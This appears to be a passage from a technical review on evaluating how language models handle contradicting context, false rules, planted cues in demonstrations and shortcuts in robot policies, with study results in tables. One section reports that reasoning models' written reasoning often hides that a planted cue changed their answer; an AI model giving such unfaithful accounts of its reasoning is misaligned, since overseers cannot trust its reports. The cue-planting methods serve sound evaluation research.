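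Models' higher accuracy in common bases is good evidence that practice in training mattered. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the changed task may be more difficult in itself. Wu and colleagues point out that base 11 has an extra digit, and that a musician asked for a note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose. Nor does lower accuracy show that a model used the old rule. An answer of 82 suggests that it did, while 84 suggests a slip, so testers should sort wrong answers here too.

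These scores describe models from 2023. Newer evidence comes from invented rules instead of number bases. In *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), after a few worked examples, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the answer that a false rule required on 81.9 per cent of 3,500 items. The model could evidently override its learned associations with little difficulty, although applying the rule was a mistake in that test.

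### Unknown facts and unbelievable edits

A model cannot answer from memory if it never learned the fact. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the memory share cannot distinguish this case from a real preference for the context. Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly when given the unedited passage. This filter is weaker than asking the questions without a passage, because the model may have read the answer in the passage instead of remembering it.

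Fouilhé and colleagues measured what each of their 31 models recalled without conflicting context. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights recalled none of the book authors, so their lack of memory-based answers about books can't show whether they rely more on memory or context. Models with at least 1.4 billion weights recalled at least 85 per cent of the capitals, which makes capitals a fair test of memory against context.

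The edited passage also has to be believable, but replacing an answer with another of the same type can leave clues to the original elsewhere in the text. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, human raters found 84 per cent of the edited passages fluent, compared with 98 per cent of the originals. They identified the intended answer in 82 per cent of the edited passages and 91 per cent of the originals, so even a careful reader would not always find the answer given in the passage.

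Deliberately absurd edits had a much larger effect. When a name replaced a date or number, T5 gave the memorised answer at least 83 per cent of the time on familiar questions. Random replacements can be absurd even when they are of the same type as the original answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports a sentence that made an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE the father of the American politician Rand Paul. A model that rejects this sentence may be using the evidence sensibly.

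To control for the disturbance that editing causes, Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", which creates no conflict. The model still gave neither name at least 15 per cent of the time. Some of these replies differed only in wording, so exact matching missed them. Of 40 "neither" replies to ordinary substitutions, 8 were versions of the original or the substitute, such as "the astros" for the Houston Astros.

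Even good edits may not represent normal use. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models reject their context more often in artificial test sets than when given documents that a search system retrieved. The same group also found in experiments that a contradicting passage changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change often.

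### The wording decides what the test measures

Studies of contradicting passages have reported very different results for how often models follow the context. Jeripity Venkata argues that these studies covered three different situations. If the model sees only a document, the quality of that document should matter most. If the model's own answer is also an option, the result should depend on how well it knows the fact. If the instruction names a source, the result should depend on the instruction.

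To test this, Jeripity Venkata gave five models one-sentence contradictions of facts from PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects. Two conditions used about 450 questions. In one, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In the other, it had answered in an earlier turn and then saw the sentence as a new source that disagreed. The other two conditions used 100 questions, with a prompt instructing the model to rely only on the document in one and on its own knowledge in the other. The table gives the percentage of context answers. Its last two columns leave out replies that matched neither answer.

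| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | "Only the document" | "Your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

The instruction had by far the largest effect. Changing it reduced GPT-5.5's answers from context from 100 to 6.1 per cent, with the same contradictory sentence in the prompt. All five models can therefore use the sentence, and an answer from memory in the other conditions does not necessarily mean that they failed to read it. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini could also ignore the sentence when told to, but Llama and DeepSeek did so much less reliably.

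Replies that matched neither the context answer nor the memory answer affect how two of the results should be read. After committing to an answer, DeepSeek gave far fewer context answers than Llama, but a quarter of its replies matched neither. About 21 per cent of DeepSeek's replies were therefore memory answers, compared with at least 21 per cent of Llama's, so DeepSeek did not clearly rely more on memory. When Gemini was instructed to use its own knowledge, its results by popularity imply that 49 of its 100 replies matched neither answer, so its 11.8 per cent is 6 replies out of 51. Gemini probably lacked the relevant knowledge, since it answered only 46 per cent of the full set of questions correctly without a document.

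In the commitment condition, the model's first answer is already in the context, so the model could repeat it by copying instead of recall. GPT-5.5 switched to the new answer for 94.6 per cent of the questions about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 71.0 per cent of those about the most-viewed, which is some evidence that memory matters as well. A stricter control would be to put an answer that the model would not have given into its earlier turn and measure whether the model repeats it as often as its own answers.

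Jeripity Venkata uses the first situation to reconcile Longpre and colleagues' results with those of a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, in which models followed fluent counter-evidence about 96 per cent of the time. The proposed explanation is that substituting names made Longpre and colleagues' passages incoherent. But Jeripity Venkata's experiment did not vary coherence, and the two earlier studies also used very different models.

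In a more direct test, Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a one-sentence false claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens. The share of context answers rose in all 31 models, by between 1 and 57 percentage points, with a median of 19. Length alone does not consistently explain the rise, because inserting 128 tokens of unrelated biology between the false claim and the question raised the share from 29 to 93 per cent in one Pythia model but lowered it by up to 39 points in other families. The amount of evidence may also matter. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), a system that read many passages at once had a memory share below 3.6 per cent on one set of questions and 8.5 per cent on another.

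A few words in the question can matter more than all of this. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a false statement about a country's capital, then asked for the capital. In a plain question-and-answer format, the model never gave the memory answer. When it had to complete a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", it gave the memory answer 95.0 per cent of the time. "Of course" may suggest common knowledge, while a question straight after a statement resembles a reading exercise.

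The tester therefore has to decide which behaviour the test is about. "According to the passage, who fought the United States?" tests reading, and a memory answer is an error. The same question without "according to the passage" tests which source the model uses by default. "Ignoring the passage, who really fought the United States?" tests whether it can set the context aside. Asking both explicit versions gives a measure that rewards neither blind obedience nor stubbornness:

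selectivity = P(context answer | passage should decide) − P(context answer | memory should decide).

A model that always follows or always ignores the passage scores 0. GPT-5.5 scores 0.94 and DeepSeek V3 scores 0.29 on the figures in the table.

### When the false rule should lose

In ordinary use, people rarely state so clearly which source a model should use. Li, Liu and colleagues built FakeContext-Bench to test whether a model can infer this. The benchmark has 700 false theories, each with five items. In one item, a user presents a personal theory of mechanics in which force equals mass times final velocity divided by time. After three worked examples, the user asks for the "actual average net force" on a real 4-kilogram object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds.

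The two rules give

false rule: 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons,

physics: 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons.

The benchmark counts 8 as correct. Its main score, the Reality Rate, is the memory share, with real-world answers counted as memory answers, so a high share is good here.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest Reality Rate of six 2026 models, at 55.1 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest, at 13.6 per cent, and the other four scored between 37 and 45 per cent. Among Qwen3 models without further training, as size increased from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the score on ICLEval, a general test of in-context learning, rose from 44.9 to 72.3 per cent, but the Reality Rate fell from 27.6 to 24.1 per cent.

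Removing the worked examples raised the Qwen3 models' Reality Rate by 29.8 points on average, while removing only the user's statement raised it by 7.5. Symbol tuning, which trains models on demonstrations with arbitrary labels, lowered the rate of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 24.1 to 8.3 per cent. Li, Liu and colleagues instead trained the model on a mixture of rules that applied to the query and rules that did not. This raised the rate to 36.9 per cent and the ICLEval score to 78.4, so the model got better at resisting bad examples without losing its ability to learn from examples.

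Low scores on this benchmark are weaker evidence of gullibility than they appear. Someone who supplies a theory, three examples and a fourth problem in the same format may well want the theory applied, despite the word "actual". A model could answer 24 because of that interpretation rather than a belief about physics. Asking for the force "under the theory above" and again "under standard physics" would show whether the model can distinguish the two when the request is clear.

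### Real documents and their fictional twins

Memory can influence a model's answers even when nothing in the context contradicts it. For example, a model may reason better about the Apollo space programme than about an invented one because the names and events are familiar. Comparing a real document with an unrelated fictional one cannot show this, because one may be harder than the other.

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles with ten fictional versions. Each version keeps the original sentences but changes the names, dates and numbers. Handwritten rules keep events in order and make totals add up, and each new number is close to the old one. With 12 questions per document, there are 1,200 real and 12,000 fictional items. The nine models were instructed to use only the document.

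The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the models. The last column shows what percentage of wrong answers to reasoning questions about fictional documents repeated the answer from the real document.

| Model | Real | Fictional | Gap | Errors that repeat the real answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | 3.37 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.67 | 90.28 | 3.38 | 1.3 |
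| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.75 | 88.80 | 2.95 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25 | 85.91 | 1.34 | 1.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | 5.31 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25 | 76.88 | 1.37 | 3.2 |

All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower with the fictional version on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document. A gap of a few points can be a large relative increase in errors for a strong model. Claude's overall error rate rose from 4.3 to 7.7 per cent, a factor of 1.8.

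The models rarely gave the real answer. Invented names might not have triggered the memory, so Tighidet and colleagues also kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. In the four models they tested this way, the real answer still made up only 2 to 3 per cent of the errors on reasoning questions. This fits Jeripity Venkata's finding that models follow a contradictory document when the instructions tell them to rely on it alone.

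Something other than recitation must explain most of the gap. Invented names may be harder to read, since they tend to consist of rare word pieces, which Niu and colleagues found harder for models to copy. Accuracy also fell on questions that required only finding an answer in the text, and the drop was significant for six of the nine models. But names don't explain the whole gap, because changing only the numbers and dates lowered Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy by 4.5 points on questions whose answers stayed the same. A third set of documents, with real but obscure names, would help separate the effect of unfamiliar facts from that of unfamiliar spelling.

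Mixing real and invented details might lower accuracy more than inventing everything, because the familiar details contradict the new ones. In six of seven models, accuracy was lowest when the program had replaced 50 to 80 per cent of the details, and was 0.4 to 0.9 points higher when it had replaced them all. These differences are too small to establish that the contradictions caused the dip.

### A judge can create the effect

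Short answers such as "Taiwan" are easy to sort by matching words. Longer texts usually need a judge, and a language model used as the judge may itself have trouble with contradicted facts. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, asked nine models to turn short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. The facts were real, contradicted or fictional. Two judge models then rated each text's faithfulness to its list from 1 to 5.

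Kimi K3 rated texts based on contradicted facts 0.049 points lower than texts based on real facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview rated the same texts and scored those based on contradicted facts 0.177 points lower. Kimi agreed more closely with human annotators. On a sample that the researchers had not used to adjust the judges' instructions, its agreement with them was 0.71, compared with 0.35 for DeepSeek, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

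Overall agreement is not enough, however, because a judge can be more lenient in one condition than in another:

measured difference = true difference + (bias on contradicted facts − bias on real facts).

Kimi's scores were higher than the annotators' by 0.35 points for real facts and by 0.16 for contradicted ones. The second term is therefore −0.19, several times the measured difference of −0.049. Subtracting it would turn the penalty for contradicted facts into a small advantage. This correction is rough, because the annotated sample deliberately included a wider spread of scores than the full set, but it leaves even the direction of the true difference uncertain.

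An average near zero can also hide individual cases where the model answers from memory. When the list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the historically correct 1620, despite instructions to preserve every value. Counting such cases would be more informative than an average rating.

A human-labelled sample used to check a judge should cover every condition. Tighidet and colleagues' judge agreed with a human annotator on all 200 examples checked, but the 95 per cent interval for its error rate still extends to 1.8 per cent. Errors at that rate could explain much of a three-point gap if they were all on the fictional documents.

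## Planting misleading cues in the prompt

Demonstrations can mislead a model even when nothing in them is false. If every positive review is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant, the model can predict the labels from either the subject or the sentiment. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a shortcut picked up this way "acquired", to distinguish it from preferences the model already has from training. A tester can easily edit the demonstrations to plant such a cue, then remove or reverse it.

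### Two features that fit every demonstration

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, define the basic design. Let h₁ and h₂ be two features, each of which assigns 0 or 1 to any text x. Demonstrations are underspecified if both features match the label y in every one of them:

y = h₁(x) = h₂(x).

The test items are texts on which the features disagree. If f(x) is the model's answer to x, then

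h-accuracy = share of test items for which f(x) = h(x).

In the example with reviews, h₁ is the sentiment and h₂ is the subject.

| Review | Sentiment (h₁) | Subject (h₂) | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, film | 1 | 1 | demonstration, label 1 |
| Negative, restaurant | 0 | 0 | demonstration, label 0 |
| Positive, restaurant | 1 | 0 | test item |
| Negative, film | 0 | 1 | test item |

A model that answers 1 to a positive restaurant review is following sentiment, and one that answers 0 is following the subject. Si and colleagues gave the models 16 demonstrations in random order, eight with each label, and no instruction. They used 1,200 test items, divided equally between the two kinds, and averaged results over three sets of demonstrations. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, text-davinci-002, matched the sentiment in 92.4 per cent of its answers and the subject in 7.6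 per cent. The base version, davinci, split more evenly, at 56.1 and 43.9 per cent.

The two h-accuracies always add up to 100 per cent, so a score near 50 could come from a model that uses both features or from one that guesses. Adding test items on which the features agree separates these cases. Suppose a model uses h₁ on a share u₁ of the items, uses h₂ on a share u₂, and tosses a coin on the rest. If A is its accuracy where the features agree, and H is its h₁-accuracy where they disagree, then

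u₁ = A + H − 1 and u₂ = A − H.

When H = 0.5, an A of 0.9 means the model uses each feature on 40 per cent of the items, while an A of 0.5 means it guesses on every item.

### A preference or an inability?

Si and colleagues ran their tests in January 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They tested whether models used the intended feature or a distractor, such as length, punctuation or shared words, in four kinds of task. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the intended feature, averaged over distractors. In the "half settled" columns, eight of the 16 demonstrations fit only the intended feature.

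| Task | Base, ambiguous | Base, half settled | Tuned, ambiguous | Tuned, half settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 89.3 | – | 97.3 | – |
| Toxicity of comments | 45.8 | 51.1 | 45.9 | 57.5 |
| Sentence inference | 31.9 | 53.2 | 66.1 | 77.5 |
| Yes/no questions on a passage | 38.2 | 54.1 | 73.4 | 76.5 |

Both models strongly favoured sentiment over its distractors. On the two tasks with a pair of texts, the base model tended to favour the distractors, while the instruction-tuned model tended to favour the intended task, perhaps because its tuning had included similar tasks.

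However, the base model's leaning may not be a preference. Even when half of the demonstrations ruled out the distractor, its answers matched the intended feature only 53 to 54 per cent of the time on those tasks, which is close to guessing. It probably could not judge whether one sentence followed from another, so it had no choice between the two rules. The averages also combine distractors with different results. On sentence inference, 88.5 per cent of the base model's answers followed the genre of the text, but only 41.9 per cent followed the presence of a negation.

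Si and colleagues then added an instruction to use the distractor. On average, this raised the tuned model's distractor accuracy by 24.2 points, to 54.7 per cent, and lowered the base model's by 2.4 points. With the film and restaurant reviews, an instruction to name the source of the review raised the tuned model's subject accuracy from 7.6 to 98.9 per cent, while the base model's fell from 43.9 to 22.4 per cent. The base model could use the subject, because it reached 99.0 per cent when the labels were "movie" and "other" instead of 1 and 0, but it could not act on the instruction.

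The selectivity measure for contradicted facts also applies here. It is the share of answers that match the intended feature when the instruction specifies that feature, minus the same share when the instruction specifies the distractor. For the tuned model, selectivity is 0.38 on sentence inference, 0.37 on toxicity and 0.16 on yes/no questions. For the base model, it is within 0.02 of zero on all three.

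### When a preference is a mistake

The main objection to this design is that if two features fit the demonstrations equally well, neither is wrong. Si and colleagues point out that a user could have intended either one. For example, if positive film reviews are labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews are labelled 0, the labels could refer to the sentiment of the review or to its subject.

A preference for one rule can be sound reasoning. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4 strings of five to seven binary digits with labels that fit both a simple rule (copy the first digit) and a more complex one (take the majority value of three digits). On new strings where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 followed the simple one. Its answers agreed with the majority rule more often when the examples fit only that rule, so it had not merely ignored the more complex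 rule.

Probability theory can justify a preference for copying rules over majority rules. With five digits, there are five rules that copy one digit and ten that take a majority of three. If a learner treats the two families as equally likely and splits each family's probability evenly among its rules, each copying rule has a probability of 1/10 and each majority rule 1/20. If the examples fit exactly one rule from each family, the copying rule remains twice as probable.

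A preference is therefore a shortcut only if something else in the prompt specifies the task, such as an instruction, informative label words or demonstrations that rule out the cue. The model must also be able to do that task. For example, the tuned GPT-3 model followed a review's final punctuation mark in 0.9 per cent of its answers to ambiguous prompts, and in only about 15 per cent when instructed to. It may have failed to follow the instruction, or it may have been bad at noticing punctuation. Testing it on a prompt in which punctuation is the only feature that fits the labels would help to distinguish these explanations.

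### Trigger words

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted a cue in prompts that also specified the task. Their sentiment prompts had four demonstrations labelled "positive" or "negative", which makes the task fairly clear. They added a trigger to the end of every demonstration with one of the labels, say "positive". The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test items with the other label. A model that follows the trigger instead of judging sentiment will call these negative items positive.

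Extra text might lower accuracy by itself, so Tang and colleagues also tested the trigger in only one place at a time. Accuracy changed by less than 7 points when the trigger was only in the demonstrations and by less than 4 when it was only in the test items. When it was in both, GPT-2 Large's accuracy fell from 63.5 to 22.0 per cent on one set of film reviews. Random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, so the model must often have followed the trigger.

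They concluded that larger models rely on triggers more. Across three datasets, the trigger word lowered accuracy by an average of 33.7 points in GPT-2 Large but only 1.0 in the smallest GPT-2. But the smallest model scored about 51 per cent without any trigger, so it had hardly learned the task. The OPT models make a fairer comparison because all of them could do the tasks. The table averages their results over four classification datasets and two extraction datasets, in which the model must find a film director's name or a departure date in a sentence.

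| Model | Classification: accuracy without trigger | Drop with word | Drop with sentence | Extraction: drop with word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 | 11.5 |
| OPT 2.7B | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 | 8.4 |
| OPT 6.7B | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 | 6.5 |
| OPT 13B | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 | 4.7 |

In classification, the trigger word harmed the largest model most, but the trigger sentence affected all four models about equally. In extraction, larger models had smaller drops in performance, although Tang and colleagues report the opposite trend there as well.

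Inserted sentences are also easy to notice, so results with them may not carry over to the cues in ordinary data. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, used input length as the cue, so they didn't need to add text. For each of seven datasets with two classes, they drew the demonstrations for one class from its longest inputs and those for the other from its shortest. They then sorted the test items into six groups by length. A model that has picked up the cue does better on test items whose length matches the demonstrations for their class. Long inputs may also be harder to classify, so they repeated the test after swapping which class had the long demonstrations.

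Models with 2.7 to 8 billion weights picked up the length cue, even in one dataset where the average difference was only about three words. Schoch and Ji found no consistent effect of size in OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion weights. Song and colleagues cite several other studies in which larger models were more prone to shortcuts, and suggest that larger models are better at learning any link between inputs and labels, including a misleading one. This is plausible, but the OPT results give it little support.

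Adding demonstrations also changed the two effects differently. The effect of Tang and colleagues' trigger sentence mostly shrank as demonstrations increased from two to eight, while the length bias appeared at about eight demonstrations and usually grew as their number rose to 32. An odd sentence may stand out after one example, whereas a difference in average length takes several examples to detect.

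A model that follows a planted cue did not necessarily learn it from the prompt, because it may already have been using that cue. In *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT on pairs of sentences that share most of their words. Without demonstrations, it was 26.3 points less accurate when the second sentence did not follow from the first than when it did. This reliance on shared words came from training, so a tester who plants a cue should also run the test items without demonstrations.

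### Marked answers and wrong examples in newer tests

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, planted cues in prompts given to models that write out their reasoning before answering, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. In one test, a black square marked the right option in a series of easy questions. The final question, from MMLU, had a square beside an option that could be wrong. They counted a switch if the model chose the marked option with the cue but a different option without it.

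Across seven types of cue, the reasoning models typically changed their answers on 10 to 30 per cent of the questions, though some models changed less often with particular cues. Randomness and small changes to the prompt changed only 1 to 5 per cent of answers, so the cues caused most of the switches.

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether a planted cue influenced its answer. When the black square had changed the answer, the reasoning described its influence in 17 per cent of cases for the Qwen model, 25 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 35 per cent for Gemini. The best model without this kind of training did so in 3 per cent.

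The earlier objection also applies to the black square. If the square has marked the right answer every time, it is some evidence about the next answer, and a user may have put it there as a hint. Gemini gave this reason in one response for choosing the marked option. If a test had only wrong cues, a model would score well by ignoring all cues, including useful ones.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, therefore use two measures:

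- **Harmful-cue following** is the share of questions on which a cue for a wrong option makes the model choose that option, among the questions it answers correctly without a cue.
- **Helpful-cue following** is the share on which a cue for the right option makes the model answer correctly, among the questions it answers wrongly without a cue.

They applied these measures to four methods that train a model to give the same answer with and without a cue, in this case a suggested answer placed before the question. All four methods made models follow harmful cues less, but correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The models had learned to give the training cue less weight but were no better at judging whether it was right. The benefit was smaller on five other types of cue, including black squares and wrongly labelled demonstrations.

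Two scoring problems in this study also apply to other tests with lettered options. For up to a fifth of the prompts, the letter that a model ranked first as its next word differed from the answer it then wrote. One trained model answered D to 54 per cent of the questions without a cue. Such a model appears to resist any cue for A, B or C, so the tester should check how often it chooses each letter when there is no cue.

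Gupta and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models from 2024, and the reasoning models above are also well behind the best models of late 2026. The closest evidence on 2026 flagship models comes from Li, Liu and colleagues' experiment with false theories. Strong models can evidently still follow misleading demonstrations, but in that test the user had also stated the misleading rule openly.

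### Cues in the arrangement of the prompt

The labels and their order can provide cues even if the tester has planted nothing in the texts. The table lists the main ones, with a control for each.

| Cue | Answer from a model that follows it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest label | the label with most demonstrations | use each label equally often |
| Latest label | the label just before the query | shuffle, and put each label last equally often |
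| Regular alternation | the next label in the pattern | shuffle, and reject regular orders |
| Repeated phrase | the label that accompanied the phrase | pair the phrase equally often with every label |
| Similar demonstration | the label of the demonstration most like the query | remove near-duplicates |

**Most common label.** Qwen3-8B's failure on dogs when all eight demonstrations had the label "cat" was typical. The six base models that Liu tested this way had an accuracy of at most 12 per cent, compared with 51 to 86 per cent when the prompt used both labels equally. But eight identical labels are also evidence that the task is to say "cat" every time, so this result alone does not prove that the models made a mistake. The effect also depends on the prompt's format. Two instruction-tuned models lost 52 to 87 points with the demonstrations in plain text, but one of them, Llama 3.2 3B,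 lost only 18 points in the usual chat format.

Demographic group becomes a cue if most positive examples in a prompt come from one group and most negative ones from another, even when the prompt has as many positive examples as negative ones. *BiasICL* (2025), a study of models that take images and text, varies the share of positive labels within each group as well as in the whole prompt.

**Latest label.** Liu replaced one of the eight demonstrations with a correctly labelled dog. This had no effect when the dog came first, but raised accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent when it came last. Liu therefore recommends ending a prompt with a correct example of a different class. But the test items were all dogs, so a model that repeated the last label would also have scored 100 per cent. Testing the same prompt on cats would show whether the last example had made the model do the task or had just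 replaced one bias with another.

Calibration can correct a model's general bias towards a label. It works like Jang and colleagues' correction for the demonstration shortcut, but estimates the bias from an empty query such as "N/A". In Liu's animal task, calibration left a 40-point difference between prompts whose demonstrations all had the same label and prompts with balanced labels, so the demonstrations still need to be balanced.

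**Alternation.** In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B pairs of numbers, each labelled "Baz" or "Rud". A straight line through the grid of possible pairs separated the two classes. When the labels strictly alternated, the model gave every query the next label in the pattern, regardless of the query's numbers. It did so in all ten sets of demonstrations, even for number pairs that the prompt had already shown with the other label. Longer patterns, such as one that repeats after eight labels, had little or no effect.

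The labels in this experiment were balanced, so balancing does not prevent the problem. Shuffling usually prevents it in long prompts but is less reliable in short ones. Two labels that each occur twice can appear in six orders, two of which strictly alternate. When each label occurs eight times, only two of the 12,870 possible orders strictly alternate. For prompts with few demonstrations, the tester should choose the orders deliberately and run each set of demonstrations in several of them.

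Tang and colleagues found that repeating a trigger word up to eight times within a demonstration increased its effect. When Liu gave the labels a shared word, changing them to "very positive" and "very negative", the probability that a model began its answer with "very" rose from below 0.001 to between 0.74 and 0.98. When both labels were equally common, the models still mostly chose the right sentiment after "very". They had therefore copied the form of the labels while still doing the task, which a tester who scored only the first word would miss.

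To test whether a model copies the label of a similar demonstration, Chua and Evans included the query itself among the demonstrations with a wrong label. They warned in the prompt that some labels might be wrong, so a model that could answer the question had good reason to ignore that demonstration.

Partial matches can have a similar effect. In Confavreux and colleagues' task, after a few demonstrations, Llama 3 8B tended to give a new pair the label of an earlier pair that shared one of its numbers. Copying labels this way helps when one number alone determines the class, and accuracy was higher on such tasks than on most others. The model also did well when the task was to identify the larger number, a comparison it probably learned in training.

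Removing duplicate sentences would not remove such overlaps. The tester can instead choose queries whose most similar demonstrations have the wrong label for the query, so that copying their label gives a different answer from doing the task.

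## Finding cues that replaced the instruction during training

A tester can remove a cue from a prompt by editing the prompt, but a cue that a model learned to follow during training is harder to deal with, because the rule for following it is in the weights and the tester may not know what the cue is. A model learns such a rule when the training data make the instruction unnecessary. For example, if a robot sees a chest of drawers only when the instruction is "open the drawer", it can learn to open drawers on sight, and reading the instruction would not lower its training error.

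Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, express the usefulness of an instruction as conditional mutual information. With o for what the model observes, ℓ for the instruction and a for the correct action,

I(a; ℓ | o) = H(a | o) − H(a | o, ℓ),

where H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose that two tasks are equally common and require different actions, and that a cue in the scene is the only other sign of the task.

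| Share of episodes in which the cue matches the task | Information the instruction adds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit |

With a perfect match, training gives the model no reason to read the instruction. At 99 per cent it gives only a weak one.

### Robots that follow the camera view

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They learn by imitating demonstrations, which a laboratory often collects with one task per scene. Gerigk and colleagues write T for the task in the instruction, Z for an irrelevant visual cue, U for the visual information that the task requires and A for the action. A shortcut becomes possible when task and cue share information in the training data:

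I_train(T; Z) > 0.

The intended policy is π(A | U, T), and the shortcut policy is π(A | U, Z).

The main experiment uses two simulated tasks in which a robot arm must pick up a bowl from one of two places. In training, each task has its own camera angle. The test pairs each task's instruction with the other task's camera angle. The shortcut rate is the share of these crossed episodes in which the robot attempts the task that matches the camera angle. The robot counts as attempting that task if its gripper is nearer to the wrong bowl when it first closes.

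The table shows the percentage of episodes for the most strongly separated camera angles, averaged over three training runs. "Neither" is 100 minus the sum of the two columns before it.

| Model | Matched: success | Crossed: success | Crossed: follows view | Crossed: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70 | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| π0.5 | 66 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| MiniVLA | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37 | 4 | 45 | 51 |
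| SmolVLA | 62 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

π0 and SmolVLA both had very low success rates on the crossed test, but π0 went for the wrong bowl almost every time and SmolVLA never did. Some of SmolVLA's failures are probably ordinary execution errors, since it completed only 62 per cent of the matched episodes.

In a second simulation, the robot had to place a cube on a mat to the left or right. In training, a brown background went with the left mat and a white one with the right. SmolVLA succeeded in 98 per cent of matched episodes, so clumsiness cannot explain why it succeeded in only 5 per cent of crossed ones. Its shortcut rate was again 0. The background evidently did not determine which task it attempted, but changing the background still disrupted its movement. A shortcut rate of zero therefore does not mean that the model ignores the cue. The other four models in this test followed the background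 in every crossed episode.

Resistance to one cue is also weak evidence of resistance to another. On a physical robot, SmolVLA never attempted the wrong task when cup colour was the only cue, but it did in 27.5 per cent of crossed episodes when a towel in the background also matched the task. For SmolVLA-V1, which uses an older vision-language model, the rate rose from 17.5 to 100 per cent. Each condition had one training run and 40 crossed episodes.

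Models trained on the same demonstrations can thus differ greatly, so the data alone do not determine whether a shortcut forms. General ability does not predict it either. Gerigk and colleagues built a version of SmolVLA around Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average benchmark score of the vision-language models they tried, but this version had a low success rate and a high shortcut rate. Training runs of the same model can also differ widely. SmolVLA-V1's shortcut rate on the bowl task had a standard deviation of 26 points over three runs.

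### Action margin and language share

Running a robot through hundreds of episodes is slow. Gerigk and colleagues therefore propose a measure, the action margin, that needs only the first camera frame. They average the model's final-layer activity at the positions that produce the action, which gives a list of numbers h. Averaging h over the training episodes of each task gives two reference points. For a crossed input x, c_task is the reference point with the same instruction, and c_cue is the one with the same view. The action margin is

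m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖,

where ‖ ‖ is distance. If h(x) lies 6 units from c_task and 2 from c_cue, and the reference points are 5 apart, then m = 0.8. Values near 1 mean that the model represents the crossed input much like the task that matches the view, and values near −1 that it represents it like the instructed task.

Across 21 combinations of model and camera separation, the ranking by action margin closely matched the ranking by shortcut rate (Kendall's τ = 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match). The evidence is narrow because the 21 combinations come from only seven models and one pair of tasks. Computing the margin also requires crossed inputs, so the tester must already suspect a particular cue.

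A related measure, the language share, compares two changes along the line between the reference points. S_L is how far h moves when the instruction changes and the image stays the same. S_V is how far it moves when the view changes and the instruction stays the same. Then

language share = |S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|).

If changing the instruction moves h by 2 units and changing the view moves it by 8, the share is 0.2.

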